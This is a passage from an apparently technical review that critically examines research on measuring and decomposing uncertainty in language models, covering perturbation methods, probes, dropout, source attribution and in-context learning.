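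Zur and colleagues used only four examples, which they chose because the model was unsure of the answer. The most common answer to each question had to appear in four to six of ten trial responses. Each base path provides 100 or more tokens to compare, but neighbouring tokens usually have nearly the same outcome distribution, so they are far from independent. In the book example, both curves drop sharply at the same word, and that single drop could produce most of the correlation.

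The correlation is also with the probability of one answer, which is not the same as uncertainty. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 5%. If another answer has the remaining 95%, the model is nearly certain, and the entropy is 0.20 nats. If three other answers share the 95% equally, the entropy is 1.24 nats. A model that already gives the target answer 95% of the time is also nearly certain, but its steering success can't exceed 5 percentage points.

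A more basic problem is that the correlation would appear even if steering were equally powerful at every token. If steering always multiplied the odds of the target answer by ten, it would raise a probability of 1% to 9%, 24% to 76%, and 90% to 99%, so steering success would be 8, 52 and 9 percentage points. When the target is unlikely, steering success is roughly proportional to the target's original probability, so the logarithms of the two would be almost perfectly correlated. The observed correlation therefore doesn't show that the model's hidden states become harder to change once it has committed to an answer.

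Measuring the change in log-odds would test this better. A tenfold increase in the odds raises the log-odds by 2.3, whatever the original probability. If the change became smaller after the word "loss", the hidden states would have become harder to steer in a way that the outcome probabilities alone don't explain. This test would require more than ten continuations per token, because if steering raised the probability of the right answer from 1% to 9%, all ten would miss it 38% of the time. The measured success would then be slightly negative, which has no logarithm, and the paper doesn't explain how the correlation treats such cases.

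Steering that starts earlier in a response acts on more tokens, so success should tend to decline along the path even if the model stays equally unsure. The steering vector also comes from late in the responses, where the answer has probably already appeared, so it may partly encode which answer the model has written. Neither effect explains why success dropped abruptly at the word "loss". The other three examples also show sharp shifts in both curves at the change points. This agreement suggests more strongly than the correlation does that steering success picks up the same forks as resampling.

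However, using steering success to find those forks doesn't save compute. Building the vector takes at least 1,000 responses for each target answer, and calculating steering success requires $o_t(A)$, which comes from the same resampling it would need to replace.

### Predicting the outcome from hidden states

Predicting the outcome distribution from the hidden state would take much less compute than generating continuations. Zur and colleagues tried this with linear probes, simple models that predict from a weighted sum of activations. They trained the probes on ten algebra questions from AQuA and measured the KL divergence between the predicted and actual outcome distributions (lower is better).

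The probe had a loss of 0.11 when it used hidden states from layer 8 of Llama, which generated the responses. A probe that used Gemma-2 2B Instruct's hidden states for the same text had a loss of 0.19. Always predicting the most common answer gave a loss of 0.85, and assigning every answer equal probability gave 1.53. Since both models processed the same text, Zur and colleagues argue that the probe did better with Llama's hidden states because they contain information about Llama's own future decisions that isn't in the text.

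Most of what the probes learned was available from the text, though. The Gemma probe improved on always predicting the most common answer by about nine tenths as much as the Llama probe did. The remaining gap of 0.08 might reflect private information, but Llama is also the larger model and may simply represent the text better. To find out, one could predict Gemma's outcomes from both models' hidden states. Private information would be the likely explanation if Gemma's states predicted them better, but if Llama's did, Llama probably just represents the text better.

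The test data were also too similar to the training data. Zur and colleagues tested the probes on tokens left out of training, but these came from the same responses as the training tokens. Because the outcome distribution usually changes little from one token to the next, a probe can do well by identifying which part of the response a token belongs to and repeating the distribution of its neighbours. Both models' hidden states contain that information, so the comparison with Gemma controls for it only partly. To replace resampling, a probe would have to work on responses, and preferably questions, that were not in its training data.

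### Where a stated confidence comes from

A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains information, but not whether the model uses it. Activation patching tests this by replacing a hidden state and measuring how the output changes. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used it on a version of Llama trained to state its confidence after answering. The training reduced expected calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049 and changed the next-token probabilities mostly at the digit that states the confidence.

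Patching the hidden state at that digit had almost no effect, while patching randomly chosen reasoning tokens had a substantially larger one on average. Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a special marker when it became unsure in the middle of its reasoning. Patching the state at the marker had an effect, but patching random reasoning tokens again had a larger one. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model forms its confidence over the course of the reasoning and only outputs it at the end.

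This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it, and Guo and colleagues call their results suggestive. A language model predicts each token from the hidden state at the previous token. If they patched the state at the digit itself, the model had already produced the digit, so little could have changed. Even if they patched the state just before it, later layers could recover much of the missing information from earlier tokens. Patching a reasoning token, however, may disrupt everything that follows, including the answer. Showing that reasoning tokens carry information about confidence in particular would require patches that change the stated confidence but not the answer.

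### Random noise as a substitute for other models

Random perturbations are instead meant to approximate training many models on the same data. Those models would probably agree on answers that the data determine and disagree on the rest, and their disagreement would measure epistemic uncertainty. Because training many large models is too expensive, researchers make small random changes to one model and treat each altered copy as another model that the same data could have produced.

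In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) add noise to the activations in a model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. For each answer, they draw random numbers between 0 and a chosen maximum and add them to the activations in a range of layers, using the same numbers in each layer because independent ones might cancel out. Adding this noise has approximately the same effect as changing the model's bias terms, the constants it adds at each layer.

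They tested this with Llama-2-7B-chat on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, adding noise of up to 0.07 in layers 20 to 32. The model answered each problem ten times, and they used the entropy of the final answers to predict whether the most common one was wrong. At a temperature of 0.5, the noise raised the AUROC of this prediction from 0.716 to 0.761. It didn't reduce accuracy, which went from 23.6% to 24.1%, or about six more problems. They also report improvements over ordinary sampling across a range of datasets, models and uncertainty measures.

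Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary sampling mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty, while the noise adds epistemic uncertainty. As evidence that the two are complementary, they report a correlation of 0.58 across problems between entropy from sampling without noise and entropy from noise with greedy decoding. But each entropy came from only ten answers, so even two estimates of the same quantity would have a correlation below 1. Correlating the entropies from two sets of ten answers, sampled the same way, would show how much of the gap comes from the small samples.

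The improvement could also come from greater variety in the answers. At a low temperature, a model may give the same wrong answer ten times, and anything that makes its answers vary more can expose the error. In experiments by Song and colleagues, raising the temperature improved error detection by semantic entropy. The GSM8K comparison used only a temperature of 0.5, so it can't show whether noise helps in a way that a higher temperature wouldn't.

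Altered copies also resemble other trained models only roughly. Training data constrain some combinations of weights much more tightly than others, whereas this noise treats every selected activation alike. If the data repeat a false claim, every model trained on them might learn it. An error learned this firmly could persist under noise, just as it does under repeated sampling.

### Small changes to the weights

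Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TokUR*, perturb the weights of the attention layers, which move information between tokens. If $W_0$ is the original weight matrix, the perturbed one is

$$W=W_0+U'\epsilon^\top$$

The matrix $\epsilon$ contains random numbers from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The few columns of $U'$ are the output directions in which the original matrix has its strongest effect, so the noise changes the layer's output only in those directions. This low-rank change requires far fewer random numbers than changing every weight independently.

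The unperturbed model writes the response. At each token, several perturbed versions then calculate their own next-token distributions for the same prefix, using new noise each time. If $p_\theta$ is the distribution from the perturbed weights $\theta$ and $\bar p$ is the average of these distributions, the uncertainty about the next token $y_t$ separates into two parts:

$$H(\bar p)=\mathbb E_\theta\,H(p_\theta)+I(y_t;\theta)$$

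Zhang and colleagues call the first part aleatoric and the second epistemic. This is the same identity that divides uncertainty among tokens, with the choice of weights in place of the choice of token. Suppose there are two perturbed versions of the model and two possible tokens. If both versions give each token a probability of 0.5, all 0.69 nats of uncertainty are aleatoric. If one version gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9, then 0.33 nats are aleatoric and 0.37 are epistemic.

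The size of the epistemic part depends on how much noise the researcher adds. When the noise is small, doubling it roughly quadruples this part. A value of 0.1 nats therefore cannot be interpreted by itself, but comparing two responses under the same amount of noise can still be informative.

Zhang and colleagues score a response by summing the epistemic uncertainty of its tokens. They report that this score identified incorrect solutions better than the comparison methods on three sets of maths problems, and that it helped choose the best of several solutions. Length may be a confound, because each token adds a non-negative amount, so longer responses tend to get higher scores, and models often write more when a problem is hard. Response length alone would be a useful baseline.

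The method also measures only the immediate effect on the next token. The perturbed versions never generate their own continuations, so the score, like next-token entropy, can't distinguish a fork from a choice of wording.

### Robots that disagree with themselves

Part of this problem does not arise with robots, because small differences in their output have a physical meaning. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) applies low-rank weight changes to models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It compares the movements planned by the original model and four perturbed copies, and uses the variance as a warning of failure. Only the original model controls the robot. Each copy keeps the same weight changes throughout a task, and all five models use the same random draws when generating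 movements, so the disagreement comes only from the weights.

In 6,000 simulated attempts with altered positions, surroundings or objects, the variance predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.814 for sampling five plans from the original model. Changing the weights did better than sampling in all 12 groups of tasks, and even a single perturbed copy averaged 0.852. This supports Liu and colleagues' argument that perturbing a model can reveal something that resampling its output misses.

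However, the advantage depends partly on how one scores the samples. Another method measured the spread of the robot's hand positions in the same sampled plans. It had an average AUROC of 0.843 and beat the weight changes in six of the 12 groups. About three quarters of its overall deficit came from one group, in which it scored 0.428 and the weight changes scored 0.640. Without that group, its average would be 0.880, compared with 0.886 for the weight changes.

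Lee and Har also tested a real robot arm that had learned to put a green cup in a box, this time giving it a black cup. Over 50 attempts, changing the weights gave an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.803 for sampling and 0.948 for a detector of unfamiliar inputs. When failures come mostly from unfamiliar objects, measuring unfamiliarity directly may work better than measuring how stable the output is.

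### Mixing the last few layers

In *Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) perturb a model without rerunning most of it. They use Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which handles images and text, to infer what people intend from their social-media posts or purchases. For each token of a single response, they average the hidden states from the last five layers, using random weights that add up to 1. The model's output layer turns this mixture into a next-token distribution. They do this ten times, average the ten distributions and calculate the entropy of the result.

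This score is the entropy of an average distribution, which is the *total* uncertainty in the formula above, although Gao and colleagues describe it as epistemic uncertainty. If all ten mixtures gave the same even split between two tokens, the score would be 0.69 nats even though the mixing made no difference. Subtracting the average entropy of the ten distributions would isolate the effect of the mixing.

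Gao and colleagues then pass the sequence of token scores through another model, which they train on responses labelled as right or wrong. On inputs whose images and text matched, the final score predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.631 for social-media posts and 0.548 for purchases. Average token entropy, which needs no mixing or training, scored 0.578 and 0.514. Semantic entropy scored 0.496 and 0.525 and took about six times as much computation as the new method.

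The results are modest, and the trained model may account for much of the gain. In a separate run on the social-media posts, removing one part of the model's training objective lowered the AUROC from 0.676 to 0.638. This drop of 0.038 is most of the 0.053 difference between the full method and average token entropy. Training the same model on ordinary token entropies would show how much the mixing contributes.

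### Dropout as a source of practice errors

Dropout sets a random share of activations to zero. Developers have long used it during training to make neural networks more robust. Monte Carlo dropout, an older method of estimating uncertainty, keeps it on while the network makes predictions. Liu and colleagues point out that this method is hard to justify for the many language models trained without dropout.

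Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, instead use dropout to create training data for a probe that predicts whether a model's answer is right. The probe can learn this only if its training examples include enough wrong answers, and when only easy questions are available, the model gets nearly all of them right. Hager and colleagues therefore apply dropout to the attention layers so that the model makes mistakes on easy science and common-sense questions. They train the probe on the perturbed hidden states, then turn dropout off and use the probe on hard questions.

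The experiments covered three models, two hard question sets (GPQA and MMLU-Pro), and probes that read the hidden state either before or after the answer. Dropout improved the Brier score in 11 of the 12 combinations. For Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA, it lowered the after-answer probe's score from 0.494 to 0.227 (lower is better). The improvement was mostly in calibration. AUROC fell in half of the combinations, so the probes became less overconfident without generally getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

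The original probes were so overconfident that a large improvement could still leave a poor result. Always stating 50% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.25, and the dropout probes did worse than that in eight of the 12 combinations. On a set of easy questions, which the models answered correctly 93% to 98% of the time, dropout worsened the Brier score in five of six cases.

Hager and colleagues also tried training the probes to detect uncertainty using ambiguous questions instead of dropout. This improved the Brier score in only eight of the 12 combinations and often made the ranking much worse. A probe that can detect ambiguous questions apparently doesn't learn to detect questions the model can't answer, which is some evidence that the two kinds of uncertainty look different in the hidden states.

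### How large should the perturbation be?

All these random methods depend on the size of the perturbation. Suppose a model always picks the more probable of two answers, and noise adds a normally distributed amount to the gap between their log-probabilities. The leading answer is ahead by 2 on one question (probabilities of 88% and 12%) and by only 0.2 on another (55% and 45%). The table gives the share of runs in which the noise reverses the answer.

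| Standard deviation of the noise | Lead of 2 | Lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 2% |
| 2 | 16% | 46% |
| 20 | 46% | 50% |

Ten runs with the smallest noise will usually all give the same answer to each question, while the largest noise makes both answers close to random. Only the middle amount clearly separates the confident choice from the uncertain one. Comparing probabilities instead of chosen answers can reveal the effects of smaller noise, but it doesn't help when the noise is too large.

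Hager and colleagues found this pattern with dropout. As they increased the dropout rate, the Brier score first improved and then got worse. They attribute the worsening to hidden states that no longer resemble those of the original model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average cosine similarity between perturbed and original states was 0.91 with 4% dropout, 0.68 with 16% and 0.49 with 24%. There is little reason to expect a probe to work on the original model if it was trained on states that model never produces.

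The best perturbation strength varied widely in the robot experiments. In simulation, Lee and Har got the best results at 0.6 with one model, $\pi_{0.5}$, and at 0.05 with another. After they trained $\pi_{0.5}$ further for the real robot arm, its best strength was 0.10, with an AUROC of 0.750. At 0.30, half its best strength in simulation, the AUROC was 0.400, which is worse than guessing. The real-robot test included only ten failures, so the AUROC differences between strengths of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 are too small to interpret, but the drop at 0.30 is large.

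Absolute amounts of noise are even harder to compare across language models. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, perturbed one sentence in a prompt and increased the strength until eight models began to fail simple comprehension questions. Mistral-Small-24B stayed above 95% accuracy up to a noise level of only 0.004, while Seed-OSS-36B stayed above it up to 0.27, nearly 70 times as much. One likely reason is that typical activations are larger in some models than in others. The limits for dropout, which removes a share of the activations, varied much less, from 46% to 86%.

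The output may also change abruptly as a perturbation grows. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found regions of hidden states where small changes barely affect the output, but at the edges of these regions the output is very sensitive to change. The regions seem to correspond to differences in meaning, and they are more sharply defined in larger models and later in training.

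If this holds for the states from which a model produces its answers, small noise will have almost no effect until it is large enough to cross an edge. Testing several noise levels would therefore measure stability better than testing one, because it would show roughly how far away the edge is rather than only whether the noise reaches it. This distance indicates uncertainty about the answer only if the answer changes across the edge, and some edges may separate different wordings of the same answer.

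Perturbations can also affect a model in ways that have little to do with the question. When Fornasiere and colleagues perturbed one of two sentences and asked models which one it was, every model reached at least about 80% accuracy at some strength, and most reached 100%. The models could do this at strengths that left them able to answer simple questions. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, began to identify the sentence with dropout at a rate just above 6%, and its comprehension held up to 46%. Hager and colleagues used a rate between these two, 16%, for the same model, but they applied dropout to different parts of the model and to more than one sentence.

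A model that can detect noise might express more doubt or change its answer because of the noise itself, which would make a random perturbation a misleading measure of uncertainty. Fornasiere and colleagues didn't test this. As with inserted answers, a simple check is to apply the same perturbation to questions the model otherwise always answers correctly.

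## Tracing uncertainty to its source

When a model answers a question from a document, its uncertainty may come from the question's wording, the document's content, or the way the two fit together. Source attribution changes the wording and the document one at a time and then together. The joint change is necessary because two changes that have no effect separately can have a large effect together.

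Suppose there are two wordings and two documents, and the model gives the correct answer with these probabilities:

| | Document 1 | Document 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wording 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

This could happen if wording 2 refers to someone by a nickname that only document 1 explains. If a researcher starts with wording 1 and document 1, changing either one alone does not affect the probability. If the researcher starts with wording 2 and document 2, changing either one alone raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9.

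### Splitting the variance

Averaging over all the combinations avoids this dependence on the starting point. Let $f(a,b)$ be the probability of a correct answer with wording $a$ and document $b$, each drawn independently, and let $\mu$ be its overall average. The main effect of a wording is how far its average over all documents lies from $\mu$. The main effect of a document is defined in the same way, and the interaction is whatever remains:

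$$\alpha(a)=\mathbb E_b f(a,b)-\mu,\qquad \beta(b)=\mathbb E_a f(a,b)-\mu$$

$$\gamma(a,b)=f(a,b)-\mu-\alpha(a)-\beta(b)$$

To get the variance, square $f-\mu=\alpha+\beta+\gamma$ and average. The product $\alpha\beta$ averages zero because the draws are independent and both effects average zero. The products with $\gamma$ also average zero, because $\gamma$ averages zero over the documents for every wording and over the wordings for every document. This leaves

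$$\operatorname{Var}(f)=\operatorname{Var}(\alpha)+\operatorname{Var}(\beta)+\operatorname{Var}(\gamma)$$

In the example, $\mu$ is 0.7. Wording 1 averages 0.9 and wording 2 averages 0.5, so the main effects of wording are +0.2 and −0.2, with a variance of 0.04. The documents have the same averages and also contribute 0.04. The interaction is +0.2 or −0.2 in every cell, which adds another 0.04. The total is 0.12, divided equally among wording, document and interaction.

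These figures describe differences in probability between combinations. Individual answers also vary because the model samples them. If we score each answer as 1 when correct and 0 when wrong, the total variance is $0.7\times0.3=0.21$, of which 0.12 comes from differences between combinations and 0.09 from sampling within them.

Entropy can be split in a similar way. The pooled right and wrong answers have an entropy of 0.611 nats. Knowing only the wording or only the document removes 0.102 nats on average, and knowing both removes 0.286, so the interaction accounts for 0.082.

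### What the shares depend on

The shares depend on how often each variant occurs. If document 2 appears only 10% of the time, the share due to wording falls from 33% to 5%, even though the model's behavior in every cell is unchanged. The claim that "a third of the uncertainty comes from the wording" therefore applies to a particular mix of wordings and documents.

Some interactions also depend on whether effects are measured in probability or log-odds. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.5, and two changes each multiply its odds by nine. Either change alone raises the probability to 0.9, but both together raise it only to 0.988, because a probability can't exceed 1. This is a large interaction in probability, but there is none in log-odds, where the two effects add.

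Sampling noise can look like an effect of the source. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) notes that a simple decomposition treats the average answer for each prompt as exact. A two-by-two experiment splits the variation between combinations into three parts, one for each source and one for their interaction. On average, noise inflates each part by the mean variance within combinations divided by the total number of answers. If a model ignores both sources and is evenly split between two answers, five answers per combination will give each part an average value of $0.25/20=0.0125$. The paper uses a statistical model that pulls noisy averages towards a common mean. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures sensitivity to prompts, instead treats its estimate of the prompt's share as an upper limit, since it includes variation between runs.

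The prompt variants must also keep the task, the inserted content and the answer format constant, as *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires.

Some methods separate sources of uncertainty without measuring how they interact. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) varies the question's wording, the model's parameters and the decoding one at a time. The paper notes that the three results do not add up to a total, partly because an ambiguous prompt can also make the decoding more variable. *SafetyRepro* (2026) reports an interaction share for scores on safety benchmarks, but its statistical model omits the interaction between the decoding method and the examples in the prompt, so any such effect is counted in the unexplained remainder.

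### Heart scans and health records

*Analysis of Image-and-Text Uncertainty Propagation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which Xia and colleagues cite as their example of source attribution, applies this design to medical predictions. The study tested M3D, a model that reads three-dimensional medical images together with text. Given heart scans and health records from the UK Biobank, a large medical database, M3D had to choose among 11 categories of heart disease for predictions one, three or five years ahead. The study used 611 pairs of scans and records for the one-year predictions and 1,223 for each of the longer periods.

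For each patient, they made 20 altered scans and 20 altered records. The scans came from different moments in the heartbeat, and the researchers rotated, zoomed, sheared and shifted them and added noise. Each altered record contained a random five or six of 17 items, such as age, blood pressure and family history, which GPT then reworded. Tang and colleagues measured the variance of the predictions when they altered only the scan ($s_I^2$), only the record ($s_T^2$), and both ($s_{IT}^2$). They then fitted a linear regression across patients:

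$$s_{IT}^2=\beta_1s_I^2+\beta_2s_T^2+\beta_3s_Is_T+\epsilon$$

The theory behind the equation gives the coefficients in terms of the model's derivatives. Tang and colleagues tried to calculate these on 60 pairs, but the results varied so much between patients that they estimated the coefficients by regression instead.

They repeated the fit with better inputs. The better scans showed the heart from other angles, with less noise and no distortion, and the better records contained 10 to 12 items with milder rewording. The last two columns give the average size of the variance from altering one input, measured as the L2 norm of a list of variances, one per disease category.

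| Inputs | $\beta_1$ (scan) | $\beta_2$ (record) | $\beta_3$ (cross term) | R² | Scan only | Record only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.24 | 0.90 | −0.20 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Better scans | 0.24 | 0.88 | −0.21 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Better records | 0.21 | 0.93 | −0.22 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Both better | 0.22 | 0.91 | −0.22 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

R² is the share of the differences in joint variance that the regression explains. Tang and colleagues suggest that the record contributes more to the overall uncertainty because its coefficient is larger. They also conclude that the coefficients are stable enough to reuse with new data and prediction tasks.

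In the fitted model, the effects of the two inputs are far from additive. If they were additive, both variances would have a coefficient of 1 and the cross term would have a coefficient of 0. With the average values for the original inputs, including 0.17 for the cross term, the model predicts a joint variance of about $0.24\times0.18+0.90\times0.40-0.20\times0.17=0.37$. This is approximate because norms don't add exactly, but it is slightly less than the 0.40 from altering the record alone, so altering the scan as well apparently made the predictions no more variable.

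The scan coefficient may be small partly because the altered records had already scattered the predictions about as widely as possible, leaving little room for the scan to add variance. With 20 predictions and one category per prediction, the norm can't exceed about 0.41, which it reaches when the predictions split almost evenly among three diseases. The reported 0.42 is above this limit, so some detail of the calculation probably differed from the description, and the variance may not have been near its maximum.

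### Why the record seems to matter more

The comparison depends on how strongly the researchers altered each input. Leaving out 11 or 12 of the 17 facts about a patient removes information that may determine the right diagnosis, whereas rotating a scan by up to 15 degrees mostly leaves the same heart visible. These changes are not obviously equal in size. When the altered records kept more facts and the rewording was milder, the variance from the record alone fell from 0.40 to 0.35, or to 0.28 if the scans were better too. *Uncertainty-o* (2025), which perturbs several kinds of input together to estimate a model's total uncertainty, also found that its results depended on the strength of the perturbations and were best when it paired perturbations of similar strength.

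A researcher could compare sources fairly by matching the perturbations to the errors expected in practice, such as the usual noise in a hospital's scans and gaps in its records. The result would help in deciding whether to repeat a scan or complete a record, but it would apply only to that hospital's mix of errors.

The cross term doesn't measure interaction either. Tang and colleagues call $s_Is_T$ the covariance term, but it is a product of two standard deviations. A covariance would also depend on whether the two changes tend to push the prediction in the same direction. The product is positive whenever each change affects the prediction by itself, whether or not the changes interact.

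It can also be zero when the interaction is large. In the example with two wordings and two documents, changing either one alone from the first cell has no effect, so both single-source variances are zero. The regression equation predicts zero joint variance whatever its coefficients, but the actual variance is 0.12. The method might still work well if such cases are rare among heart patients, but the regression can't detect them from the single-source experiments.

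The evidence that the coefficients are stable consists of non-significant tests. An analysis of variance (ANOVA) across the four kinds of input gave p-values of 0.41, 0.33 and 0.89 for the three coefficients, and a second ANOVA across the three prediction periods gave 0.70, 0.95 and 0.98. Each condition had only five fits, so the tests could have missed real differences. Confidence intervals would show how large those differences could be. The averages are better evidence, since the record coefficient stayed between 0.88 and 0.93. But every fit used the same model, the same database and similar alterations, so the coefficients may not carry over to another model or kind of perturbation.

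The R² values would also be easier to interpret alongside a simpler prediction that uses only the variance from the record. Accuracy fell significantly when Tang and colleagues removed either the scan or the record entirely, so the model needed both, even though the scan's coefficient was small.

### When the image and the question don't fit

Uncertainty that comes from a combination of inputs seems harder to detect. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that answer questions about images, using photos and questions from blind people. It sorted uncertain cases by whether the problem lay in the photo (such as blur), the question, or the combination (such as a question about "this bottle" when the photo shows several). On eight of the nine models, methods based on uncertainty were worst at distinguishing the combined cases from clear ones.

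They also added uncertainty on purpose and checked whether three scores based on repeated answers rose more often than sampling noise would explain. The scores did so in 117 of 168 settings with altered images and 61 of 120 with altered questions, but in only 16 of 40 with changes meant to create a mismatch between image and question. GPT-4o wrote the mismatched questions, and nobody checked them. When the researchers edited questions about simple shapes so that several objects definitely fit the description, two models' scores responded clearly. The low count for mismatches may therefore be partly due to questions that weren't ambiguous.

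Some of the apparent success at detecting bad photos had little to do with measuring how much the answers varied. Gemma 4 12B refused to answer 71% of questions with bad photos, compared with 3% of clear ones. The length of its answer alone detected bad photos with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. Wang and colleagues also tested only whether a score could separate each kind of uncertainty from clear inputs, not whether it could distinguish bad photos from bad questions, which is necessary to identify the source of the uncertainty.

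### Clarifying the question

An ambiguous question can be tested more directly by making it clear. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, use the example "Who is the president of this country?" Knowing more about politics won't settle the answer, because the question doesn't name the country. Their method has a language model write several clarifications, such as one stating that the country is the US. The main model then answers the question with each clarification $C$ added, and the entropy of the pooled answers splits in the same way as it did for perturbed weights:

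$$H(Y)=I(Y;C)+\mathbb E_C\,H(Y\mid C)$$

Hou and colleagues treat the first part, the disagreement between clarifications, as aleatoric uncertainty from ambiguity. They treat the average entropy that remains after clarification as epistemic if ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. They acknowledge that this departs from the usual definition.

With GPT-3.5, the ambiguity part of the uncertainty estimate detected ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.717 on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset that marks which questions are ambiguous. Semantic entropy scored 0.549. On a set of instructions deliberately made ambiguous for the study, the scores were 0.813 and 0.660. When the datasets' own clarifications replaced the generated ones, the method's scores rose to 0.898 on AmbigQA and 0.967 on the instructions. The method therefore depends heavily on whether the clarifying model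 finds the right ambiguity.

The entropy in the formula is calculated from the pooled answers, which can differ greatly from the answers to the original question. If a model always assumes that "this country" is the US, its original answers have no entropy, but the pooled answers are evenly split if half the clarifications specify France. Hou and colleagues' method can therefore detect an ambiguity that the model ignores, but the formula doesn't explain any uncertainty in the model's original answers.

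A fall in uncertainty after clarification doesn't prove that the question was ambiguous, because the added text may also help the model recall the answer. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) first used a separate method to attribute each uncertain answer from Llama 3 8B to ambiguity, missing knowledge or both. Clarifying the question then reduced uncertainty by 37.1% in the cases attributed to ambiguity and by 28.1% in those attributed to missing knowledge. The reduction was larger for ambiguity, as expected, but the difference is much too small to identify the source of uncertainty from the effect of clarification alone.

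### Choosing the examples in a prompt

A prompt can also contain solved examples, from which the model works out what to do with a new query. This is called in-context learning. The model may be unsure because the examples are misleading, because the query is hard to classify, or because it can't learn the task from a few examples.

Ling, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for In-Context Learning of Large Language Models*, varied the examples. For each query, they drew four sets of examples and collected ten answers with each set using beam search, a decoding method that keeps several of the most probable continuations. They split the entropy with the same formula as Hou and colleagues, but labelled the disagreement between sets of examples as aleatoric uncertainty and the average entropy within a set as epistemic uncertainty.

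Ling and colleagues used each part to predict classification errors by three sizes of Llama 2 on five datasets, with two ways of choosing the examples. The entropy within a set had the higher AUROC in 26 of the 30 combinations. This doesn't show that missing knowledge caused most of the errors, because the ten answers came from one unchanged model. They used beam search as a substitute for sampling different model parameters, but it mainly shows which answers are probable under that model.

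Their two versions of the method also classify the interaction between examples and model settings differently. The entropy version first measures how much the choice of examples explains, then counts the remainder, including the interaction, as epistemic. The variance version first measures how much the settings explain, then counts the remainder, including the interaction, as aleatoric. If examples, settings and interaction each contributed 0.04, the aleatoric share would be one third under the entropy version and two thirds under the variance version.

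### Adding an imagined example

*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si et al., 2025) instead assumes that the model acts as if it were inferring a hidden rule $\theta$ from the examples. Uncertainty that would disappear if the model knew the rule is epistemic, and the rest is aleatoric.

Nobody can observe the hidden rule, so they add one more example to the prompt. They choose an extra question $z$, have the model supply an answer $u$, and then ask the original query again. Knowing the rule would be at least as informative as seeing one more example of it. The average entropy after adding the example is therefore an upper limit on the aleatoric uncertainty:

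$$\mathbb E_\theta\,H(y\mid\theta)\le\mathbb E_u\,H(y\mid z,u)$$

Suppose the existing examples leave two rules equally likely, one giving answer A 90% of the time and the other 10%. The total entropy is 0.69 nats, of which 0.33 would remain if the rule were known. If the extra question follows the same rule, one imagined answer makes one of the rules 90% likely and lowers the average entropy to 0.47. The method would therefore give at most 0.47 nats of aleatoric uncertainty and at least 0.22 of epistemic uncertainty, when the true values are 0.33 and 0.37.

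Jayasekera and colleagues try several extra questions and use the one that gives the lowest limit. This is risky if the model doesn't behave as the theory assumes. As with inserted answers, a model that just copies the imagined answer would seem to have learned a lot from it. To guard against this, they average over different orders of the examples, and reject any extra question for which the prediction, averaged over the imagined answers, differs too much from the original. They acknowledge that a model can pass these checks without following the theory.

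They tested the epistemic part in a game with five buttons, one of which paid out more often than the others. A player should explore buttons it knows little about, but gains nothing from exploring a button just because its payouts are random. In the worst 30% of runs, exploring by epistemic variance lost less than exploring by total variance in all six comparisons. Averaged over all runs, it lost less in four of the six. In the worst runs, however, a standard algorithm that uses no language model did better in five of the six comparisons.

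Epistemic uncertainty should signal unfamiliar questions, but it didn't do so reliably. The examples came from one of three question sets and the unfamiliar queries from another. Epistemic uncertainty had a higher AUROC than total uncertainty in four of the six pairings, but its AUROC was below 0.5, worse than guessing, in three.

Jayasekera and colleagues point out that Ling and colleagues define the two kinds of uncertainty in a non-standard way. The names differ so much between studies that it is safer to compare what each one varied:

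| Study | What it varies | Name for the effect of varying it | Name for the remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues | Paraphrases of the question | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
| Hou and colleagues | Clarifications of the question | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| Ling and colleagues | Sets of examples | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| Jayasekera and colleagues | The answer in an added example | Epistemic | Aleatoric |

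### Testing a decomposition

A method can predict errors or unfamiliar questions without separating the sources of uncertainty correctly. To test the separation itself, Chung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, propose changing one source at a time by known amounts. To raise aleatoric uncertainty, they give more of the examples wrong labels, or change how many are questions with two right answers. To raise epistemic uncertainty, they reword the query and insert symbols into it, so that "debris" might become "de!br$is". A good estimate of aleatoric uncertainty should change with the examples and stay the same when only the query changes.

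Their own method estimates aleatoric uncertainty from inside the model. It finds the 20 attention heads (units within the attention layers) that matter most for the task, adds their combined output for the current prompt to a hidden state about a third of the way through the model, and takes the entropy of the new prediction. This output is assumed to represent the rule the model has inferred, so adding it should leave only the uncertainty in the task itself.

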